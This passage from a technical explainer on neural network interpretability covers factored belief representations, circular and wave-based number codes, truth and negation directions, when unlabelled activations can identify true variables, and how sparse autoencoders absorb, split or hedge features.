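Many processes usually run at once. Suppose that windy and calm spells come and go independently of the settled and unsettled ones, and that the current beliefs are 0.74 for unsettled and 0.6 for windy. A network could store a probability for each of the four combinations, which takes three dimensions. Because the two processes are independent, though, the probability of "unsettled and windy" is 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.444, and the other three follow in the same way, so the network only needs to store two numbers. A *factored representation* stores separate beliefs in separate parts of activation space.

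The number of dimensions a factored code saves grows quickly with the number of processes. Five processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint code needs 242 dimensions, while a factored code needs 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which code a transformer learns. They ran five small random processes in parallel. Three were ordinary three-state processes. The other two came from a wider class whose state vectors also have three numbers, but those numbers need not be probabilities. All five processes need the same number of dimensions. At each step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the training data showed that each token combined five symbols.

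They predicted that, even in networks with room for the joint code, the activations would occupy about 10 dimensions and each process would have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. In the main network, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterwards. At that threshold, the factored code would need 10 dimensions and the joint code 135. Linear regression also recovered the belief about each process with little error.

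To find each process's subspace, the researchers varied that process while holding the other four fixed. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately, compared with 12 for the combined data, so they barely overlapped. The main network's activation vectors had only 120 entries, too few for a full joint code, but versions with 480 entries gave similar results.

The experiment leaves it unclear whether the network stores beliefs about the hidden states or only probabilities for the next symbol. In these processes, each belief corresponds exactly to a set of probabilities for that process's next symbol, so a network that stored either one would look much the same.

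### When separate beliefs are not enough

A factored code loses no information if, given the token, we can update each process's hidden state without knowing the hidden states of the others. The processes may still influence one another through their outputs, because the token reveals those outputs. Shai and colleagues trained a network on a chain in which each process responded to the outputs of those before it, and the network again learned a factored code.

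Noise can violate the condition. Take two hidden yes-or-no variables, A and B, with all four combinations equally likely. A token indicates both values correctly with probability 0.8, and otherwise it is one of the four possible tokens at random. If the token indicates "yes, yes", that combination has probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85, and each of the others has probability 0.05. A and B are therefore each "yes" with probability 0.9. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives 0.81 for "yes, yes" and 0.01 for "no, no", which is a fifth of the correct 0.05. The multiplication ignores that a token that is wrong about one variable is more likely to be wrong about the other.

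Shai and colleagues added this kind of noise to their five processes. At every noise level, the network's representation first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though the noise made the factored code inaccurate. It stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise it slowly spread into additional dimensions and recovered the lost information. An analyst could therefore find neatly separated variables in a network whose data do not separate neatly, especially early in training.

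*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to simulated agents that respond to one another's actions. In one experiment, agents passed messages around a ring. Each agent's memory and pending action had nine possible combinations, so the factored code for N agents needs 8N dimensions, while the joint code needs 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, that is 40 dimensions versus 59,048. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance was within one of the 8N predicted by the factored code.

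In a two-agent experiment, researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions then moved about 98% of the way to those that probability theory gives for the altered beliefs. But such replacements did not work well for some other processes.

Hiding one agent's actions from the training data made the dataset simpler but increased the ideal belief state from 8 dimensions to about 22, because the observer now had to consider the hidden actions and both agents' states together. The trained networks also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. How neatly a network separates two variables can therefore depend on whether the data include a third.

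Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any pair of interacting sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. The same data may have several such descriptions, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will use. A network can have a factored representation with different factors from the ones the experimenter had in mind.

### Days on a circle

For some variables, the better alternative is a pair of numbers. If a network stored the days of the week along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends even though they are neighbours. On a circle, day d (from 0 to 6) has the coordinates

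(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

and moving forward two days is always the same rotation, of about 103°, including from Saturday to Monday.

These two coordinates identify the day perfectly, but a linear regression from them to the day's number explains only 66% of the variance, whichever day the numbering starts from, because a linear function can't reproduce the jump from 6 back to 0. Linear probes for the cosine and the sine would both fit perfectly.

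In *Not all language model features are one-dimensionally linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they replaced the circle coordinates for one day with those for another, the models' answers shifted towards the correct answers for the new day.

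Without this intervention, the circle would be weaker evidence, because word statistics alone can produce a circle in a plot of the activations. Words for neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. If the correlation between two months falls smoothly with their distance around the year, the main variation among the months is one cosine and one sine, which together trace a circle, whether or not the network does any calendar arithmetic.

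### Numbers as several waves

Modular addition wraps around like a clock: modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer that had learned this task. It represented each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. The network could then combine two inputs with the identity

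cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. For each possible answer c, it added up terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which all reach their maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

One frequency would in principle be enough to identify the correct answer, but the margin would be tiny. Since 113 is prime, every frequency gives some wrong answer a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. These wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding several waves widens the margin. An analyst looking for a single "size of a" direction would miss this structure.

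The researchers found the waves in the network's weights as well as its activations. Removing the important frequencies from the output damaged its accuracy, while removing the rest did not. Later work showed that finding the waves doesn't settle how a network uses them. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found similar networks that start from the same circles but add the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum of the points for a and b is

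2·cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its length depends on the difference between the inputs, which doesn't affect the answer, so such a network needs further steps to compensate. In *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a related code in three general language models, with several waves and a direction along which the value grows with the number. The idea therefore extends, in modified form, beyond networks trained only on modular addition.

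### Truth and negation

A language model might store the truth of a statement along one direction. But Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that in several models it took two. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, their finding is that the activation vector contains

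τ·G + τp·P

where G is a direction for truth in general and P is one whose meaning reverses under negation (neither needs to have length one here). The product τp has a simple interpretation. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τp is +1, the same as for "Paris is in France". It records whether the statement would be true without the "not". Truth is then the product of this variable and the polarity p, just as colour in Othello is the product of ownership and turn.

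A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate G from P, so it tends to use G + P. If the two are perpendicular, its reading on negated statements is τ(‖G‖² − ‖P‖²). This has the correct sign if G is longer, is zero if they are equally long, and has the wrong sign if P is longer. Training on both kinds of statement cancels P and leaves G.

Probe results from *The geometry of truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), later re-examined by Garg, fit this account. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities scored 75% on the negated versions in one Llama-2 model and 37% in a larger one, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained on both versions scored 96% and 99% on negated statements about a different subject, Spanish–English translations. This support is indirect because Garg did not fit the two directions himself.

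One of these results is harder to explain by negation. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored only 7% and 55% on statements that one number is smaller, although neither set contains a "not". A classifier that used only the wording scored 99% on the "larger" statements and 0% on the "smaller" ones. The smaller model's probe may have picked up a similar cue from the numbers, such as which one comes first. Reversed answers show that a probe has learned something other than truth, but a second truth direction is only one possible explanation.

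### Testing the alternatives

After a failed match, the next step is to list other variables that carry the same information for the task and test each with the same simple probe. Suppose half the weather model's reports come from Norway and half from Australia, and a linear probe cannot tell January reports from July reports. The network may store the season, winter or summer, instead. The list should include season because season and country together determine the month.

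Only some alternatives need a separate test. A linear probe gives the same result for Celsius and Fahrenheit, because each is a rescaled version of the other plus a constant. The candidates that matter differ from the original label in a nonlinear way:

- the same label relative to the speaker, the player or the place
- a probability instead of the hidden state itself
- separate parts instead of their combinations, or combinations instead of parts
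- sines and cosines instead of a position in a cycle

Splitting the data can show which candidate to try first. If the January–July probe is trained only on Norwegian reports and does well on them, but scores far below chance on Australian reports, the network probably stores something that reverses with the hemisphere. Nanda's odd-move probes showed the same pattern in Othello. A score near chance is less informative, since the probe may simply not transfer.

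The comparison is fair only if every candidate is tested on the same layer, with the same training examples and the same type of probe. A flexible probe would hide the difference between candidates, because it can convert one description into another itself. A long list of candidates also makes it more likely that one will fit by luck, so the analyst should choose the winner on one set of reports and score it on another.

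The network may also keep a second copy in some other form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a simple way to check for this in Othello. The researchers trained a probe for each square at the end of layer 5, removed its directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on the same 50,000 games. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. This rules out another linear copy of the board at that layer, though not a nonlinear one.

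## When unlabelled activations can reveal the true variables

All of these tests require candidate variables chosen in advance and labels for them. SAEs and similar tools use only the activation vectors. Whether they can find the true variables depends on how the variables are distributed and how the network combines them, and sometimes no amount of data is enough. Researchers call a variable *identifiable* if the available data determine it in principle, up to some stated set of changes, such as a change of sign or scale.

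### Why the axes can be invisible

Suppose that a layer stores temperature and wind speed along two perpendicular directions, with strengths a and b. The two vary independently, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is then proportional to

exp(−a²/2) · exp(−b²/2) = exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the activation vectors form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. For example, the mixtures

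u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. An analyst who sees only the cloud has no reason to prefer a and b to u and v, and more data would only give a sharper picture of the same round cloud.

Most other distributions leave a trace of the true axes. Let m be the average of a⁴, and suppose that b⁴ has the same average. With means of 0 and variances of 1, the average of u⁴ is

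(m + 6 + m)/4 = (m + 3)/2

Here m is the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Mixing two independent copies of the variable equally, and rescaling the result to variance 1, halves the distance between m and 3. For a uniform variable, m rises from 1.8 to 2.4. For a variable that is zero on 90% of days and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16, m falls from 10 to 6.5. A Gaussian has m = 3, so mixing changes nothing. When the variables are not Gaussian, the analyst can find the true axes by looking for the directions where m is furthest from 3.

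Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent. It can recover independent, non-Gaussian variables from a linear mixture, up to their order, sign and scale.

When the variables are sparse, an even simpler criterion is to choose the axes with the fewest active strengths on average. If temperature and wind each have a nonzero strength on 10% of days, an average of 0.2 strengths are active per day. But u and v are both active whenever temperature or wind is (unless a and b cancel exactly), which happens on 19% of days. They average 0.38 active strengths per day, so the true axes give the sparser description.

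Sparse dictionary learning uses this criterion and, unlike standard ICA, can look for more directions than there are dimensions, as superposition requires. Its guarantees typically assume that few directions are active at once, that no small group of directions is linearly dependent, and that the data contain many different combinations of active directions. SAEs are a fast approximation to this method, so its guarantees don't automatically apply to them.

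### When the mixture is nonlinear

ICA's guarantee assumes a linear mixture. Without such a restriction, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that recovery without labels is impossible in general. For any two or more independent continuous variables, they showed how to construct infinitely many alternative sets with exactly the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. The construction has four steps:

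1. Replace each variable with its percentile, which makes it uniform.
2. Stretch each percentile into a Gaussian value.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values, so that each new value mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo the stretching and then the conversion to percentiles.

Suppose the temperature is at its 90th percentile and the wind speed is at its median. Their Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0, and the mixtures u and v are both 0.91, which is the 82nd percentile. If only the temperature then drops to its median, both u and v drop to their 50th percentile.

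Either pair of variables can describe the weather. A simulator could draw values for the new variables, convert them back to temperature and wind, and write reports with the same distribution as before. A tool that separates temperature from wind necessarily mixes the new variables, and the reports contain no evidence favouring either pair. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), this remains true even with infinite data.

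The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, but real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a layer's activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, weighted by strengths that are mostly zero, and a tool may be able to recover those strengths. However, the strengths measure whatever quantities the layer represents, which may be "unpleasant outside" rather than temperature.

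Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known variables, such as an object's shape and position. The choice among six methods explained 37% of the variation in how well the models separated these variables. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point for training. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which models separated the variables well. These models were not SAEs, but the result is a reason not to treat low reconstruction error as evidence that an SAE has found the true variables.

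### What makes recovery possible again

A little extra information can resolve even the Gaussian case. If the layer has two dimensions and no noise, thermometer readings for two different days are usually enough to solve for the two weights that recover the temperature from the activations. A layer with a thousand dimensions would need about a thousand readings, unless the analyst already had a short list of candidate directions.

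Intervening on one variable at a time in the data also helps. If we change the temperature and hold the wind fixed, the difference between the activation vectors before and after the change points along the temperature direction. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Squires and others that recovers variables from data in which someone has altered them individually. This is difficult with real text, because rewriting a report to describe a hotter day may also change its tone or length.

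Sometimes a change of environment can also reveal the true variables. Suppose that in winter the variance of temperature rises from 1 to 4, while the variance of wind stays at 1. Temperature and wind are still uncorrelated. But u and v, which were uncorrelated in summer, now each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Only the true axes, temperature and wind, are uncorrelated in both seasons.

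The order of the data can also help reveal the true variables. If today's temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with tomorrow's, and wind is uncorrelated from day to day, then today's u has a correlation of 0.45 with tomorrow's v. Temperature and wind have no such correlation with each other across days. Locatello and colleagues recommend temporal structure, interaction, and knowledge of which examples belong together as promising ways around their theorem.

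### Networks that make the same predictions

Predicting well also constrains what a network can represent. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that apply the softmax to logits of the form f(x) · g(y). In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the activation vector just before the logits, and g(y) is the list of output weights for token y. Suppose that a second network, with vectors f* and g* of the same length M, gives every token the same probability after every text. For any two tokens A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both networks. Taking logarithms gives

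(g(A) − g(B)) · f(x) = (g*(A) − g*(B)) · f*(x)

M pairs of tokens give M such equations. If we put the differences between output weights into the columns of two matrices, L and L*, the equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L*ᵀ f*(x)

If both matrices are invertible, one fixed matrix converts the first network's activation vectors into the second's for every text. This requires at least M + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied output weights. Roeder and colleagues call this property linear identifiability. So if a linear probe can read temperature from the last layer of one network, an adjusted probe can read it equally well from the last layer of the other.

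But the theorem doesn't determine which directions are the features. Suppose the first network stores a temperature of 2 and a humidity of 1 as (2, 1), with output weights (1, 0) for "hot" and (0, 1) for "damp". The logits are 2 and 1. A second network could store the sum of temperature and humidity in its first unit and humidity in its second, giving (3, 1), and get the same logits with the weights (1, −1) and (0, 1). The temperature and humidity directions are perpendicular in the first network but 45° apart in the second. Identifying the feature directions therefore requires a further assumption, such as sparsity.

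Roeder and colleagues compared the four public sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, the models' last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier layers, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This fits the theory but doesn't test it exactly, because the four models have activation vectors of different lengths and don't make identical predictions. Even when two networks make nearly identical predictions, a direction that affects only a few rare tokens can differ greatly between them with almost no effect on their average loss.

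### Blue squares, or blue and square

Sparsity can also favour the wrong description. Suppose a layer represents blue and red squares and circles. It has perpendicular directions for the two colours and the two shapes, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary of separate properties needs two active latents for a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary of combinations needs only one, so a tool optimised for the sparsest description will produce a "blue square" latent, even though the network uses "blue" and "square".

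The preference can reverse when more properties are present at once. Suppose that k colours and k shapes are present, and that a combination latent fires whenever both its colour and its shape are present. The number of active latents is k² for combinations and 2k for separate properties:

| Colours and shapes present | Combinations | Separate properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of each | 4 | 4 |
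| 3 of each | 9 | 6 |

With nine possible colours and nine possible shapes, separate properties also need only 18 latents in total, compared with 81 for combinations.

An SAE that penalises the sum of strengths instead of L0 may not make this switch. Suppose three colours and three shapes are all present, each with strength 1. The strengths of the six separate latents add up to 6. If nine combination latents represent the same activation vector, each has a strength of √2/3, or about 0.47, for a total of 4.24. The sum of strengths is therefore lower with the combination latents, even though L0 is lower with the separate ones (6 rather than 9).

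Even with a perfect measure of sparsity, we couldn't tell which dictionary the network uses. The network might use 81 combinations because its next layer requires them, even though 18 separate properties would describe the activations more sparsely. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Apollo Research expects features of the activations to differ from features of the model in this way whenever a method decomposes one layer in isolation.

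If the tool finds combinations such as "red square" and "red circle", we can still work out the effect of "red" from their effects together. That is enough if we only want to know which concepts are present, but individual neurons would be enough for that too, since together they contain all the information in the layer. An analyst who wants to predict how the network will treat a red triangle also needs to know whether the network has a separate feature for "red".

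### Variables that always occur together

Some variables leave no trace of their separate directions. Suppose that every hot day in the data is humid and that the humidity strength is always half the temperature strength. If the directions are t and m and the temperature strength is a, the activation vector is

a·t + (a/2)·m = a·(t + m/2)

All the vectors then lie on one line. The data determine the combined direction t + m/2, but not how it splits into t and m/2. No analysis of these activations alone can show whether later layers respond differently to t and m.

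When variables occur together in the data, an analyst can add reports in which one occurs without the other, such as reports of hot, dry days from a desert. The analyst can also write artificial reports, but if the training data included no such days, the network's activations on them may not be meaningful.

When the true variables are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the activations contain some evidence for telling them apart, but a training objective may still favour mixing them. Menon and colleagues cite a proof by Träuble and others that a model that perfectly separates correlated true variables fits the data less well than one that mixes them. SAEs merge or split correlated features in particular ways, known as hedging and absorption.

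### The geometry that each SAE assumes

SAE designs differ mainly in the function that decides which latents are active. A ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero, a JumpReLU SAE sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero, and a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out which activation vectors can switch on a latent in each design, and from this, how each design assumes concepts are arranged.

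| Design | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | The same |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose a network stores temperature along a single direction and we want a latent that fires only on mild days. A ReLU latent fires when w·h + b is positive. If it is negative on both cold and hot days, it is also negative at every point between them, so the latent can't fire on mild days alone. The latents in a TopK SAE compete to fire, so the region where each one fires can have a more flexible shape. But which latents fire depends mainly on the angle of the activation vector, so a TopK SAE also has difficulty separating mild days from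 hot days if they differ only in the vector's length.

TopK SAEs are also limited by using the same number of latents for every input. A day of the week represented on a circle takes two dimensions, while a simpler concept may take one. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can adjust the number of latents for each input.

In experiments on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the SAEs' assumptions. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found some concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that no single design will suit every case.

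Choosing the right design requires knowing how the network arranges its concepts, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out. Running two designs with different assumptions provides a partial check. If a temperature latent appears in both, it is less likely to be a result of the choice of encoder. Both could still be wrong in the same way, because both rebuild the activation vector by adding up directions.

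### Networks trained on known grammars

Menon and colleagues tested SAEs on three languages whose rules they had written: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic language, operators come before their arguments, and a count of the expressions still needed is enough to tell when a sequence is complete. The count starts at one, an operator with n arguments adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts one. They trained small two-layer transformers on each language, and more than 99% of the sequences these networks generated were valid.

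They then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and looked for latents that matched the grammar. Among the best matches, one latent for adverbs had a correlation of 0.999 with the true label, and one for adjectives reached 0.985. Another, with a correlation of 0.972, fired when an arithmetic sequence needed exactly one more expression.

But the results depended heavily on the training settings. To test an SAE, the researchers replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured what percentage of the generated sequences were still valid. For the arithmetic language, TopK SAEs averaged 99.9% without normalisation, but 0% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. For the English sentences, the averages were 92% and 0.4%. SAEs that penalised the sum of feature strengths never averaged more than about 1% on English, whatever the normalisation. Without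 knowing the grammar, an analyst would have had trouble telling which settings to trust.

Changing even the latents that matched the grammar had little or no visible effect on the network's output. When the researchers set the arithmetic latent to its maximum, to zero or to a large negative value, the network still generated the correct number of expressions. Setting the adjective latent to different values barely changed the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The network may still use these variables, perhaps through other latents.

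To find latents that do affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a penalty to SAE training. If two tokens have latent vectors l₁ and l₂, and g is the rest of the network, the penalty compares

g(λ·l₁ + (1 − λ)·l₂) with λ·g(l₁) + (1 − λ)·g(l₂)

for random values of λ between 0 and 1. It is small when blending the latents also blends the outputs. On the English sentences, the resulting latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs changed the output as predicted, although strong changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

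This penalty adds another assumption, since it favours latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. In this grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb determines which words can follow it, regardless of where it appears. The words that can follow a noun depend on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and the method found no noun latent. It also found no such latents in the bracket and arithmetic languages, where the network must keep track of earlier tokens.

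### Assumptions to state

Before claiming that a tool has recovered the true variables from unlabelled activations, an analyst should state:

- **The target.** Are the variables supposed to be those that generated the data, those that the network uses, or only a good description of the activations?
- **The mixture.** Does the layer add up strengths along fixed directions, and what evidence supports this at that layer?
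- **The distribution.** Are the variables independent, non-Gaussian or sparse, and roughly how many are active at once?
- **Separate variation.** How often does each variable change without the others, and does the dataset contain enough of these cases?
- **The geometry.** Which boundaries and numbers of dimensions does the tool assume?
- **Extra information.** Did the analyst use labels, interventions, different environments or the order of the data, including when choosing the settings?
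- **The remaining ambiguity.** Does the method determine each direction up to sign and scale, or only the whole representation up to a linear map?
- **Stability.** Do the same variables appear with other random seeds, settings and SAE designs?

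## How sparse autoencoders split and merge true features

An SAE can fail to match a variable even when the network stores it along a single direction. Depending on the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and how features occur together, the SAE may miss some cases where a feature is present, split the feature into several, or merge it with others.

### Absorption

Suppose a general feature f₁, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature f₂, such as "is the word *short*", have perpendicular directions. f₁ has strength 0.75 and occurs on 10% of tokens, while f₂ has strength 1 and occurs on 3%, always together with f₁. The activation vector's components along the two directions are then (0.75, 0) on 7% of tokens, (0.75, 1) on 3%, and (0, 0) on the remaining 90%.

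An SAE with one latent for each feature rebuilds all of these perfectly, with an L0 of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. But the vector for "short" also equals

(0.75, 1) = 1.25 · (0.6, 0.8)

so a single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it alone, as long as the latent for f₁ stays silent on those tokens.

| | Separate latents | One latent for both |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for f₁ fires on | 10% of tokens | 7% of tokens |
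| Latent for f₂ fires on | 3% of tokens | 3% of tokens |
| L0 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Average sum of strengths | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Cases of f₁ that its latent misses | 0% | 30% |

The second solution is sparser by both measures. The decoder direction of the f₁ latent is still exactly f₁, so an analyst who compared directions would report a perfect match. The problem is visible in the encoder weights, (1, −0.75), which give 0.75 on the first vector and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 on the second.

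Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption". They proved that, for a pair like this one, the sum of strengths falls steadily as the specific latent's decoder column includes more of the general direction. Their proof lets that column grow longer than one. If its length is fixed, the sum still falls, but by less, as the table shows.

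They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one. Absorption didn't require this strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on the shared cases, but with strength 0.67 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs and has no penalty on their sum.

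### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using a variable with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and trained linear probes on the activation vectors at that word. They then used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, to find the latent that best matched each letter's probe.

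No SAE matched the probes' F1 score, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which the latent fires). Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One SAE at layer 3 had a "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

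Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the answer S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent, setting it to zero had almost no effect. The network was therefore using "starts with S" on this word, and the main latent failed to fire because of the SAE.

To measure how often this happens, they counted words that met three conditions:

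1. The probe identifies the letter correctly.
2. All the letter's main latents are silent.
3. One other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, affects the answer far more than the rest.

The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of words that the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen models, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure is conservative because it ignores latents that fire weakly and words for which several latents share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

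An analyst can spot absorption by listing the cases that a latent misses. If they cluster on a few words or topics, and one specific latent fires throughout each cluster, absorption is the likely cause. A linear probe can find the missed cases, but it needs the labels that SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Interventions also have uneven effects. When researchers switched off the latent for one letter and switched on the latent for another, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. A narrower SAE reduces absorption but causes a different problem, hedging.

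### Splitting as the dictionary grows

A feature that has one latent in a smaller dictionary may be split among several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues first described this as feature splitting. In one Gemma Scope SAE, for example, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words beginning with "L" and "l".

Splitting a feature can reduce a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error without increasing L0. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0.3) for an uppercase L and (1, −0.3) for a lowercase one. A single latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 in both cases. Two latents, one along each vector, eliminate this error, and only one fires at a time, so L0 stays the same. Splitting requires only a spare latent, and larger dictionaries have more of them.

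Unlike absorption, splitting leaves no cases uncovered if we find all the parts. We can look for them by training a probe on the single best latent for a variable, then on the best two, and so on. For "L", adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each later one added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues counted any rise above 0.03 as a split. With absorption, the score tends to rise slowly, because each extra latent recovers only a word or two. The test again requires labels, and the 0.03 threshold is a judgement call.

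Splitting also means that the features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Leask and others, who observed this and argued that latents therefore aren't canonical units. Even a specific latent can sometimes be broken into smaller parts. Chanin and colleagues describe an experiment by Bussmann and others, who trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

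### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

If the dictionary is too small to give every feature its own latent, the reconstruction loss itself favours mixtures. In the example of f₁ and f₂, a single latent that points along f₁ reconstructs that feature perfectly but misses f₂ completely, giving an average squared error of 0.03. The direction with the lowest error is about (0.87, 0.50), which reduces the average to 0.017. The latent fires on the same 10% of tokens in both cases, so the two solutions have the same L0.

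*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this failure and tested it with one-latent SAEs on two artificial features. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them correctly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent also included some of the second, and when the two tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of the second. Increasing the sparsity penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated and could each occur alone. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly.

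Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers looked for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a copy of a trained SAE, then continued training both the copy and the original. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along those of the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

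In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, this measure fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. It was especially high at 4,096 latents or fewer. The test needs a second round of training, and it detects only features that the 64 new latents happen to learn.

Hedging and absorption have different symptoms. Hedging puts the same mixture of features into the encoder and the decoder, while absorption makes the two differ. A hedged latent for temperature would also respond slightly to humidity everywhere, whereas absorption would make it fail to respond on particular reports. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption and takes more computation.

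### A wrongly set L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. Four of the features were correlated with the fifth. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed a little of the fifth.

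In a larger test with 50 features, the true L0 was 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every feature, one trained at 18 still had many correct latents, and one trained at 5 had none. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

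This mixing offers a way to choose L0 without knowing the features, because decoder directions become more similar when many latents contain traces of the same feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the L0 that minimises the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, the minimum was at an L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on a few latents performed best at the L0 chosen this way. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

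The method requires training an SAE at each candidate L0. If an analyst has to guess, a high starting value is safer, because lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still produced the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong ones. But one value may not suit every variable. In the first-letter experiments, the L0 with the best F1 score differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 settings.

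### Covering a curve with many latents

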